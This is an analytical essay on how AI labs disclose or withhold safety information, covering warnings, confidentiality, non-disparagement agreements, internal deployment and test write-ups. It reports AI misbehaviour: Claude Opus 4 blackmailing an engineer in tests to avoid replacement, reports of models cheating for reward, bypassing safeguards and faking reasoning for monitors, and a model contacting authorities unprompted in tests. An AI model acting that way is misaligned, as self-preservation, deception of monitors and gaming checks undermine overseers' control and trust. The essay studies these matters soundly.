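Readers of AI labs' disclosures rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out what a lab left out. They also have to notice the omission, which was impossible to miss in the game. Both differences suggest that many readers trust silent labs too much, and the error could be large. If every lab in the model above were free to disclose and readers rated silence at 0.5, every lab below 0.5 would stay silent, and readers would rate the silent labs twice as high as they deserved on average.

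However, labs sometimes have innocent reasons for silence, and players in the game had none, so the experiment can't show whether people make enough allowance for such reasons. The guessers also had no prior opinion of the person they were playing against. Someone who already distrusts AI companies may well make the opposite mistake.

### Misleading with true statements

Withholding evidence is a passive way to mislead. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studies an active one called paltering, which it defines as using truthful statements to create a false impression. In an invented example, a journalist asks a lab whether its new model has ever tried to get out of its test environment. A press officer replies that the released version did not try to in 500 test runs. That is true, but the press officer knows that an earlier version made several attempts.

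In two pilot studies and six experiments, mostly about negotiation, Rogers and colleagues found that paltering was common and that many negotiators preferred it to outright lying. Palterers tended to get better deals than people who were fully honest, but they risked deadlock and damage to their reputations. They focused on the truth of what they had said, while their targets focused on having been misled. Targets were especially critical when the misleading statement answered a direct question, as the press officer's did.

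These results come from negotiations, so they may not apply exactly to system cards. But a similar disagreement arises when a lab defends the accuracy of each sentence to critics who object to the impression the sentences left.

A partial statement, one that is true but omits some of the evidence, is paltering only if the writer meant to mislead. The writer may instead have had little room, or the rest may have been secret. Readers can't observe intent directly, so they look for a motive.

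### Candour

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes an analyst who called it "without precedent" for entrepreneurs to describe their own technology this way. The simplest explanation for their signing is that they believed the statement.

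The best support for that view comes from current and former lab employees. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he also wrote that many executives soften their language in the press and express fear in private. Two researchers still at Anthropic agreed with him. Evan Hubinger put the risk of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried.

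Advertisers usually exaggerate in public, but Coxon describes executives understating in public. Nobody outside the companies can check what he heard, though, and he was accusing his former employers of recklessness. His account also doesn't rule out commercial use of the warnings, because a marketing department can use fears that staff sincerely hold.

Warnings can also hurt the companies that issue them. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the danger of losing control of AI. *AISN #86*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that the groups quoted leading figures at all five companies on the severity of the threat. A chief executive who thought the danger was imaginary would have no good reason to give plaintiffs such useful material.

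### Advertising

Sceptics quoted in AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* see warnings about AI's dangers as part of an effort to make AI products seem all-powerful. The timing has encouraged this suspicion. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that within a single fortnight in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published warnings, released new flagship models and filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of their shares to the public.

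Safety can also be a selling point. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, reports that Amodei told Fortune AI safety remained the company's "highest-level focus", and that this positioning has reassured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors'. Anthropic's reputation for caution therefore almost certainly helps it commercially. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, went further in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, calling the company's safety image a "veneer" that it had used to market itself.

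The most pointed version of the charge came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, which had collected Amodei's signature in 2023, led a declaration called the MisAnthropic Statement. Its signatories accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, while racing to achieve it first. The physicist Max Tegmark, a signatory, claimed that the company's leaders warn the public about the technology but boast to prospective investors that it is their "competitive advantage" (The National, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026).

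Anthropic's prospectus gives this some support. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The Center for AI Safety quotes another passage, in which Anthropic claims that its faster development is "strengthening our leadership position". These remarks don't contradict the warnings, because a technology can be both dangerous and profitable. But an investor who read only about the virtuous cycle would get a very different impression from a voter who read only about the danger.

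If the warnings are meant as advertising to the general public, they may be bad advertising. Gioino compares Anthropic with the airlines, which learned to keep any hint of danger out of their advertisements and by the 1930s were avoiding pictures of mountains, night flying and maintenance work. Anthropic ran a television advertisement that opened on a burning house and then showed rows of tombstones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought it was a parody. Gioino also cites polls that show widespread distrust of AI, although they don't show that the warnings caused it. Amodei attributes the distrust to the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised. Gioino argues that the warnings appeal to engineers, corporate buyers and investors, who take them as a sign of diligence. If so, the warnings would be good business even if they frightened everyone else.

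### Lobbying

ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, asks what the two companies stood to gain from their warnings that September. Experts and former government evaluators interviewed for the report suggested that, besides new capital, the companies could gain a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules in an unregulated market. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms, such as the military use of AI.

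This suspicion is also old. When Altman proposed licences for AI developers in 2023, critics objected that licensing could give a handful of companies a monopoly. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examined 75 safety documents from three companies. It found that the companies called for regulation selectively and spread responsibility among themselves, users and governments without making clear who was accountable. It argues that this language presents the companies as responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight. Close reading of this kind can show how a text makes a company look, but not whether its writers intended that.

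A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress provides more direct evidence. It would have overridden a significant part of state AI law. Mowshowitz, who posts online as thezvi, judged it stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Mint reports that the Center for AI Safety also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

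In its defence, Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years. This is true, and the calls began before the share sale. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Amodei has also asked for rules that would restrict his own company, including one that would let the government block the release of models. But a rule that binds every company can still favour a large one that can easily afford to comply.

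### The Calvin and Amodei exchange

Readers who can't observe a company's motive can look for actions that required a sacrifice. Such an action is good evidence of sincerity if an insincere company would have been unwilling to take it. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Amodei argued in public about whether Anthropic had taken enough such actions. Mowshowitz published Amodei's reply with a summary of both sides.

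Calvin had listed nine things he thought were hard to reconcile with Anthropic's call to slow down. Four concerned its growth, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and a project to design its own chips. Two concerned weaker safety policies. The others were a letter to Congress that the company later partly retracted, the draft bill, and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

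Amodei replied that the growth was ordinary business and predated his call to slow down, and that the policies had needed more flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the bill and the remark better. He listed actions from the past year that had lost the company money or influence, and said that this list far outweighed Calvin's. He acknowledged that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each action. The last column below gives such a motive for five of them.

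| Action | Cost that Amodei claims | What a sceptic could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filters on questions about biology | Frustrated biologists, and rivals who advertise looser filters | A customer who built a bioweapon could ruin the company |
| Holding back its most powerful models from February to June | Much of a lead of several months | Selected partners had access, and early misuse would have been expensive |
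| Support for SB 53, a California AI safety law | Political danger | Large companies can comply more easily than small ones |
| Support for limits on chip exports to China | Friction with business partners it depends on | The limits hold back Chinese rivals |
| Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control | Lost sales | The refusal makes its models harder to copy |

A possible selfish motive doesn't prove that an action was selfish, but it makes the action weaker evidence of a company's values. Readers can also infer very little about those values from a choice the company had to make. Mowshowitz accepted that the costs were substantial and didn't regard any of Anthropic's decisions as a scheme, but he thought other legitimate considerations had forced several of them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

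Amodei also mentioned Anthropic's clash with the US government in February 2026 over restrictions on the military use of the company's models. The clash is harder to explain as lobbying, since it antagonised the officials a lobbyist would want to please, and the legal battle was still going on in November. It did bring Anthropic publicity, but there were safer ways to get that.

Calvin and Amodei were partly answering different questions. Calvin's list suggests that Anthropic was still speeding up, and Amodei's suggests that it was willing to pay for some kinds of safety, but both can be true. Only Anthropic knows how much revenue it gave up, so outsiders can't add up the two lists and compare them.

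A month later Amodei announced that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He called this a significant concession, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The shares rose 15.9 per cent that day.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. It also points out that the company disclosed a delay in its October prospectus, as a risk to investors, before Amodei presented it to the public as an act of caution. The writer still believes Anthropic moved the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus is therefore better evidence of the delay than Amodei's essay, since the law brings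 it closer to Grossman's assumption that sellers can't lie. The rise in the share price is weaker evidence than it seems, because a major index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy the stock whatever they thought of the delay.

### What would settle the question

How much a warning should change a reader's mind depends on the company's motive. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that some danger is serious, and that a candid company would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if it were serious and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. A warning from that company should raise the reader's estimate to 69 per cent. If a company would warn 90 per cent of the time in either case, because warnings help sales, its warning should leave the estimate at 20 per cent. A reader who thinks the two kinds of company are equally likely should end up at about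 31 per cent.

If a lab's warning were proven to be advertising, the warning would be worthless as evidence of danger, but that wouldn't be evidence that the danger was imaginary. Any published test results would be equally strong evidence whatever the lab's motive.

Executives' internal messages would be the best evidence of whether the fear they express in public is sincere or advertising. The messages should be calmer than the essays if the fear is put on, but not if executives are as frightened in private as Coxon says. The November lawsuit might eventually make some of them public, because American courts can order companies to hand over internal documents.

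Researchers could use bill drafts and lobbying records to test the claim that the warnings are lobbying. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, while the Center for AI Safety says the company tried to weaken legislation in California. They may be talking about different bills or drafts, but the amendments Anthropic asked for would show whether its private requests matched its public ones.

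If Anthropic's warnings were mainly meant to sell shares in its IPO, they should have faded once it had raised its $81 billion. But Amodei published his next long warning 11 days after trading began. That counts against the IPO as the main motive, though the company still benefits from a high share price. It would be much stronger evidence of candour if Anthropic kept repeating a warning that clearly hurt sales.

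Other AI safety organisations have criticised Anthropic relatively little. The Center for AI Safety attributes this partly to money, claiming that Anthropic's leaders are roughly the sole funders of the field, so researchers who criticise the company fear for their grants and careers. The center was campaigning against Anthropic when it wrote this, and its claim about funding is sweeping. But if even some of these organisations don't feel free to speak, they are in much the same position as the labs in Dye's model that can't disclose, and readers shouldn't take their silence for approval.

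## Deciding what stays confidential and what staff may say

Anthropic makes information about its work confidential by default, so its staff may share only what the company has cleared for release. This spares employees from judging whether each fact is safe to share. But the rule also covers many facts that would hurt nobody if released, and outsiders can't tell which ones.

### Reasons for withholding

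A lab can test a reason for secrecy by asking who would be harmed if it published the information, how long the harm would last, and whether publishing only a summary would avoid the harm. The table gives rough answers for typical cases.

| Reason | Who would suffer | For how long | Would a summary do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous detail | The public | Until the lab fixes the weakness, or indefinitely for a weapon recipe | Yes, the result without the method |
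| Security | The lab, and the public if someone steals a dangerous model | Until the lab changes its defences | Yes, the standard it meets and who checked |
| Trade secrets | The lab and its investors | Until rivals catch up | Often, with rounded or delayed figures |
| Third parties' data | A customer, partner or victim | As long as the data identify them | Yes, without the names |
| Litigation | The lab, in court | Until the case ends | Partly, the facts without opinions about fault |
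| Securities rules | Investors, and the lab if it breaks the rules | Some months around the share sale | Yes, in the prospectus |
| Embarrassment | The lab's reputation | Until people lose interest | No, because the embarrassing part is the information |

Labs can most easily justify withholding dangerous details. If testers find a prompt that makes a released model explain how to culture a pathogen, publishing the prompt would help others get the same instructions. The lab can still tell the public that the safeguard failed, on which model and how often. Once the lab has blocked the prompt, it can usually publish the prompt too, but the instructions for culturing the pathogen remain dangerous.

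When the sensitive information belongs to somebody else, such as a company the lab's AI hacked by accident, the lab can ask permission to publish it.

Lawyers have good reason to worry about careless statements. The advocacy groups that sued five AI companies in November 2026 quoted those companies' own leaders against them. But lawsuits can last for years, and a lab that always has one pending could use litigation to justify never commenting.

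American securities law restricts promotional talk around a share offering, so that investors rely on the prospectus. It still allows a company to disclose dangers, and it requires the prospectus to list the important ones. Anthropic's prospectus included "existential risks to humanity", according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful*. A company that says its offering keeps it from discussing a serious danger should therefore be able to point to the passage in its prospectus that covers that danger.

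Labs rarely say they are withholding material because it is embarrassing, and tend to give another reason instead. One way to detect this is to ask whether the lab would show the material to someone who can keep it secret. A government biosecurity office can safely read about a pathogen, and an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement can safely read about a trade secret. If a lab refuses even these readers, it may be worried about what they would think. This check works less well during a lawsuit, when sharing a document can make it easier for the other side to obtain.

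### Unpublished safety research

Labs also keep some of their safety research to themselves. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post based partly on conversations with current and former lab employees, says confidently that this happens but is much more tentative about why. It suggests that most of the reasons are probably mundane, such as the time it takes to write up research and the sense that much of the work is too incremental to be worth a paper.

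The post also considers some less innocent reasons. A lab may want to be the only one with a safe product, or to be ready for stricter laws before its rivals. It may have found a safety technique that it considers too expensive to use, and publishing it would lead people to ask why the lab doesn't use it. Safety research also sometimes makes models more capable, so a lab may withhold it either to avoid speeding up the whole industry or to keep the advantage for itself. Outsiders can't tell these two motives apart.

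Current and former OpenAI employees disagree about how much pressure there is against publishing safety research. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research on existential risk does get published, though he added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pushback. Steven Adler, another former employee, met pushback on several projects. A former policy researcher at the company found it much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution.

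The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind made "strategic" papers on generative AI wait six months before publication, and that former researchers said the company had become wary of papers that made its Gemini models look worse than their rivals. Two Anthropic researchers described more freedom, but said teams weigh how useful publishing would be against the effort it takes.

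These are the impressions of a few people, some of them anonymous, and the rules may have changed since. The complaint about problems without solutions still deserves attention. Researchers elsewhere might be able to solve a problem if the lab publishes it, and unless attackers could exploit it, publishing does little harm except to the lab's image.

The post defends delaying the release of preliminary findings that people would probably misinterpret, because the public could start ignoring real alarms after false ones. A delay of a few weeks seems reasonable while researchers repeat an experiment. Without a deadline, the same argument could justify withholding any alarming result, since researchers can always run another check.

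### Project Glasswing

Secrecy can also hurt people outside the lab, as a dispute over Project Glasswing showed in 2026. In this project, Anthropic gave about forty companies access to Mythos, a model very good at finding weaknesses in software, so they could repair their own systems. The companies had to sign a non-disclosure agreement first.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected that the agreement stopped the companies from telling other organisations about critical weaknesses they found. In a letter his office reprinted in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), he gave the example of a large hospital or utility that discovers a weakness in its software. Smaller organisations with similar software have the same weakness but no access to Mythos, so they might never find it. He wanted participants to be free to warn trusted organisations,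 after some vetting, and asked OpenAI to do the same in its cybersecurity programme.

By 18 May Anthropic had announced exceptions that let participants share information about urgent threats with trusted partners. Gottheimer's office presents the change as a response to his letter. It describes the exceptions only in general terms, so it's hard to tell how much a small hospital gained.

The original agreement had a sound purpose, because publishing a software weakness helps attackers until the software's makers have fixed it and users have installed the fix. But as Gottheimer described it, the agreement restricted disclosure to another hospital's security team as strictly as disclosure to the public. The hospital could have received a private warning, and every week without one left it exposed. A lab drafting such an agreement should ask who needs the information to protect themselves, as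 well as who could misuse it.

### Two arguments for confidentiality by default

Suppose 1,000 well-meaning employees know a fact that would do harm if it got out, and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to share. The chance that all 1,000 judge correctly is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of a leak is about 63 per cent. When any member of a group can act alone, the outcome depends on the person whose judgement is most mistaken. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

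The risk of a leak rises with the number of people who know. It is 1 per cent with ten employees and 18 per cent with 200, the minimum number who see the full text of Anthropic's risk reports. If all 1,000 employees had to consult a colleague first, and the colleague independently missed one mistake in ten, the risk would fall from 63 to under 10 per cent.

The calculation assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Colleagues who have had the same training will tend to misjudge the same facts, which makes a leak of any particular fact less likely than 63 per cent. The calculation also ignores the opposite mistake. If a harmless and useful paper needs approval from five people, each of whom wrongly objects 10 per cent of the time, together they would block 41 per cent of such papers. Each approver a lab adds to prevent leaks will increase the amount of work it wrongly withholds.

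The other argument is that harmless facts can combine to reveal a secret. Suppose a lab wants to hide how much computing it used to train a model. One employee mentions at a conference that the training cluster has 100,000 chips. Another posts that training took nine weeks, and a third writes in a paper that the chips ran at 40 per cent of full speed. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, anyone can multiply these numbers and get about 2 × 10^26 operations. No employee gave away the secret alone, and none could have known that the other two had supplied the rest.

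So someone has to track what the lab has already released. This gets harder quickly, because ten facts form 45 pairs and 100 facts form 4,950. Companies outside AI labs face the same problem. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites interviews in which people at self-driving car companies worried that sharing crash data would reveal how their machine-learning systems worked.

Taken too far, though, this argument would forbid staff from saying almost anything, since nearly any fact reveals something. It is strongest for technical details and weaker for questions such as who can stop a release. It still applies somewhat to those questions, because an employee who says that the company is rewriting its threshold for hacking ability may reveal that the next model is close to that threshold.

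Both arguments show that an employee shouldn't decide alone to release information, but they give little guidance on how much the people in charge of clearance should approve. A lab could accept both arguments and still clear most requests within a few days.

### The LessWrong exchange

One of the most detailed public arguments about this took place on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the labs' safety practices, posted *Asks for Anthropic*, a list of about 20 requests. The exchange dates from the summer of 2024, since the posts mention Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, and a California bill that the governor vetoed that September.

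Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic was the best of the leading labs on safety and therefore the most likely to listen. He wanted it to publish redacted versions of its private security reports, report security incidents, and release everyone from agreements not to criticise it. He also suggested that it encourage staff to discuss their views with outsiders, as long as they kept its secrets and made clear that they weren't speaking for it.

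Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, replied that he already felt free to do that but found it exhausting. He ran public comments past several colleagues and often redrafted them, including the one he was writing. He asked readers to imagine a long conversation about AI risk in which they could reveal nothing they had learned from LessWrong. They would need an independent public source for every claim and have to avoid any jargon that pointed to the site. Anyone who misremembered something could expect to be called a liar, and would probably have no chance to correct the mistake. He also said that a loud minority made the forum's wider community by far the most hostile environment he spent time in.

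Another commenter, who works on policy, agreed that people who have never had a highly confidential job underestimate the strain. He worried that hostility would drive away the few lab employees who still tried to engage.

A user called aysja sympathised but said that the labs owe humanity a clearer account of what they would do if a model turned out to be dangerous. Anthropic's safety framework left much of that to the company's discretion. When she criticised Anthropic, people often told her that things would look better if she knew what was happening behind the scenes. They couldn't tell her what that was, so she had no way to check.

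Adam Scholl suggested instead that the stress arose because Anthropic's plan made little sense and so was hard to defend. As he understood it, the company was building a mind far smarter than any human and relying on "periodic vibe checks" to see whether its staff felt worried yet. He guessed that staff would find it less stressful to reassure people if they had more reassuring things to say.

Raemon, the forum moderator behind the five-word rule, thought this was unfair but saw a little truth in it. Scholl then explained that nobody can test directly for the abilities that matter most, so testers look for possible precursors. They might check whether a model can search files for passwords, as a partial sign that it could copy itself to other computers. Deciding what such a result means and what to do about it, he said, depends on subjective impressions.

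A user called dirk objected that secrecy always makes careful communication difficult, however good the plan is, and that when someone addresses a large audience, somebody will nearly always adopt an "insane misinterpretation". With hundreds of commentators, at least one misreading is almost certain. But as another participant answered, a speaker can still influence what share of readers understand correctly.

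Scholl's explanation is harder to test. Ben Pace, another critic, supported it by arguing that someone accused of stealing money has a much easier time defending themselves if they are innocent, partly because they can show the books. That is true of most accusations, but Hatfield-Dodds isn't allowed to share comparable evidence, and under strict secrecy a lab with a good plan sounds much the same as a lab with a bad one.

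The difficulty of defending Anthropic is only weak evidence that the company is behaving badly if secrecy would make it hard to defend anyway, though one participant called it strong evidence. Suppose that under strict secrecy an employee would struggle 90 per cent of the time if the company's plan were sound and 95 per cent of the time if it weren't. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should, after watching the employee struggle, think there is only about a 51 per cent chance that the plan is bad.

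One could test the two explanations by comparing how the same employees cope with discussing different subjects. If secrecy causes the stress, they should find it hard to discuss even the parts of the company's work that critics admire, but if Scholl is right, they should find this easy.

Pace mainly objected that Anthropic kept much more secret than it needed to. He argued that companies normally list what employees may not say, but on safety Anthropic seemed to list what they may say, mostly things already public. Staff had told him they wanted to explain how its safety policies might change but couldn't. He suspected that leaders had made the rules strict partly to keep employees out of public debate.

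Hatfield-Dodds answered that everyone who set the rules saw the difficulty of speaking publicly as a drawback, not a benefit. He called confidentiality by default "the only viable policy", because of the unilateralist's curse and because truths are entangled. Pace replied that, if so, Anthropic should work harder to find what it could release. He wanted whole teams to do this and the leadership to hold public question sessions. He also thought some research teams should spend 10 to 50 per cent of their time on publishable versions of their work and decisions.

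Pace was more convincing on this point. The two reasons Hatfield-Dodds gave support central clearance, but they don't explain why so little about safety policy gets cleared, since discussing it seldom reveals a training method. Pace's claim about motive is much weaker. Leaders who want to avoid debate would set strict rules, but so would cautious lawyers and busy managers. Hatfield-Dodds said that some of the communication he would welcome was waiting for overloaded people to find time.

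Anthropic has since become more open about its policies. Its public change log and regular risk reports suggest it could have released more in 2024, but they don't suggest that the earlier secrecy was deliberate obstruction.

Stein-Perlman, who began the discussion, added a note two and a half days later saying that publishing the list had been a poor use of everyone's attention. He also wrote that the replies were making him sad and distracted.

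### Agreements not to criticise

Unlike a non-disclosure agreement, which covers information, a non-disparagement agreement covers criticism, even criticism based entirely on public facts. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise the company. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, she wrote that they couldn't even acknowledge the agreement. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars.

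Sam Altman said he hadn't known. *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform* pointed out that Altman's signature was on documents that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. It also argued that Altman's defence, that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity, was misleading because the threat alone could keep people quiet. OpenAI then promised not to cancel vested equity and released former employees from the agreements, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual.

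Whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, that OpenAI had also made staff give up their right to compensation for reporting wrongdoing. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post thought OpenAI may simply have used an ordinary Silicon Valley contract without asking the right lawyers. The commenter said the regulator often penalises companies whose agreements don't explicitly let staff talk to it.

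Anthropic's terms were milder. By its own account, the company never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but it did include them by default in severance agreements until it began removing them in June 2024. McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies* that anyone who had signed such an agreement was now free to say so. He didn't deny that some of the agreements had been secret, and he said the company would still honour mutual ones.

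Pace believed the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had a mutual agreement of this kind, and challenged any Anthropic employee to deny it. Several of Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, reportedly over safety, so such an agreement would have silenced some of OpenAI's best-informed critics. The exceptions both companies made for mutual agreements are consistent with his claim but don't confirm it.

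Companies in other industries also use non-disparagement clauses. A former employee can make unfair accusations that the company can't answer without legal risk, and someone who refuses to sign usually gives up only a few weeks' pay. These are fair reasons for a modest clause that everybody knows about, but they don't justify keeping the clause secret, because the public may then mistake a former employee's silence for approval. Lifelong bans on criticism are especially hard to defend at a company whose product could harm people who aren't party to the agreement.

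### What employees have said in public

People can misunderstand a fact even after it has been cleared for release. In May 2025 Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted that if Claude Opus 4 thought a user was doing something egregiously immoral, such as faking data in a drug trial, it would contact the press or regulators. This had happened only in tests that gave the model unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions. Many readers thought it could happen to ordinary customers. Bowman deleted the post, saying that people were taking it out of context.

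Anthropic had described the behaviour in the model's system card, so Bowman hadn't leaked a secret. A colleague who checked his draft only for confidential information would have approved it. The colleague would also have needed to ask how the most striking sentence would read on its own, and to suggest putting the test conditions in that sentence.

Employees can give their opinions without revealing much about their company's technology. For example, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, backed Coxon's warning in a September 2026 post, which Davis quotes in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than humans.

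This is close to what Scholl had said two years earlier, but a senior employee said it, under his own name and with no apparent breach of confidence. His statement shows that an employee can admit a serious weakness in public, though it doesn't prove Scholl right about why Hatfield-Dodds found it stressful to speak.

Hubinger's wording leaves some doubt about whom he was speaking for. He wrote that "we" believe AI could kill all humans, then gave his own estimate of the risk, prefaced by "I personally think". The "we" could mean Anthropic, its safety researchers or people in the field generally, so readers can't learn the company's official position from this post.

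The title of Davis's column is easy to misunderstand. "The technical problems of AI safety are solved" comes from Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, where it is the first of five goals. Davis explains that it is an objective, but someone who sees only the headline could think Anthropic was announcing success, even though one of its team leaders had just written the opposite.

Employees who speak anonymously can say more. On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios published a report based on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean muy peligrosos* (2026), the sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more capable than the ones they sold, and that many employees no longer believed the more capable models could be released safely.

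The sources gave two technical reasons. Labs train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward, even by bypassing safeguards. Researchers had also relied on reading the models' written reasoning, but the most advanced models show less of it and sometimes give false reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some researchers thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models. Some discussed keeping future models for internal use only.

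Anonymous reports like this one can reveal information that a company would never approve for release, and employees who fear for their jobs may have no other safe way to speak. Two dozen sources are much better than one. But readers can't tell how the journalists found the sources, how many of them worked on the models in question, or which tests they meant. "Many employees" could be a small minority or nearly everyone, and the people most alarmed are the most likely to talk to a reporter.

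In July 2026, by comparison, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the American government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development, but didn't call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A letter that so many people, including bosses, are willing to sign is probably milder than the views of its most worried signatories. The anonymous sources probably overstate how worried staff are.

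Neither company's reply gave readers much help in judging the claims. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Anthropic was right, which makes the public's ignorance of these internal models more worrying.

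### Models that labs use themselves

Labs make most safety disclosures when they release a model, so disclosures about a model used only internally may come late or not at all. Such a model may write the code for its successors or produce their training data, and if it is faulty or compromised, it could introduce weaknesses that later models inherit. California's SB 53 requires companies to send regulators quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't specify what details to give or what to make public.

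*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four groups of questions about internal deployments. The questions also cover models that customers can use, as long as the lab gives those models privileged tasks such as AI research or maintaining important systems.

| Subject | Examples of what a lab would disclose |
|---|---|
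| Capabilities | How the model is related to public ones, its scores on a few tests of AI research ability, and its share of the lab's internal computing |
| Use | Which tasks it does, how long it works without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
| Safeguards | How the lab monitors it, whether anyone has tried to make it fool the monitors, and how it scores on tests for misaligned behaviour |
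| Governance | Which uses the lab forbids, who has access, and what happens when the model behaves worryingly |

Some of the answers would be commercially sensitive. If a lab revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public rounded or relative figures and sending exact ones to regulators, or to trusted outsiders under a confidentiality agreement. A lab could tell regulators immediately which family a new model belongs to and tell the public after a short delay. It could report test scores after each major internal update, and at least every 90 days.

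Labs have already published some information of this kind. Anthropic disclosed that its employees reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, and OpenAI disclosed that its researchers had used its coding system Codex to monitor and debug the training of new versions. These examples make the proposal more plausible, but both companies chose what to disclose, and both facts also advertise a product, whereas information about how often a human checks the model's work is less flattering.

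Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a summary can't remove the risk of embarrassment, since regulators who see the details may dislike them. They argue that it is still in a lab's interest to learn about a bad practice before it causes an accident. A lab that hopes nobody will notice the problem has less reason to accept this argument than one that expects to fix it.

Their division between public and private information also has a weakness. They would tell the public in general terms what a model does, for example that it helps with coding, and give trusted outsiders the details of how independently it works. Yet "helps with coding" is equally true of a model that suggests one line at a time and one that works alone for three days on the lab's training system. The public would not learn how independently the model works, which is the fact most relevant to safety.

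One item on their own list is a better compromise. A lab could publish whether its models generally run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human direction, along with the date and the kind of task. A competitor would learn very little from that.

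## Writing up test results and risk levels

When a lab releases a test result, most readers will see only the sentence that others quote. The lab therefore has to write that sentence so that the result is hard to quote without the conditions under which it holds.

### The blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. The card describes a group of tests in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model could read emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

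The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing the model's values. The rate was higher when the new system seemed to have different values, though Anthropic gave no figure for that version. Earlier models also tried blackmail, but less often.

The testers had deliberately left the model no way to improve its chances of survival except blackmail. It could still have accepted replacement, so the test didn't force it to blackmail anyone. When other routes were open, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision.

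Anthropic also wrote that extreme actions of this kind were "rare and difficult to elicit". Both this and the 84 per cent figure can be true, because the percentage is the share of runs in one scenario built to produce the behaviour, while "rare" refers to the whole range of situations that the testers tried.

### What the headlines left out

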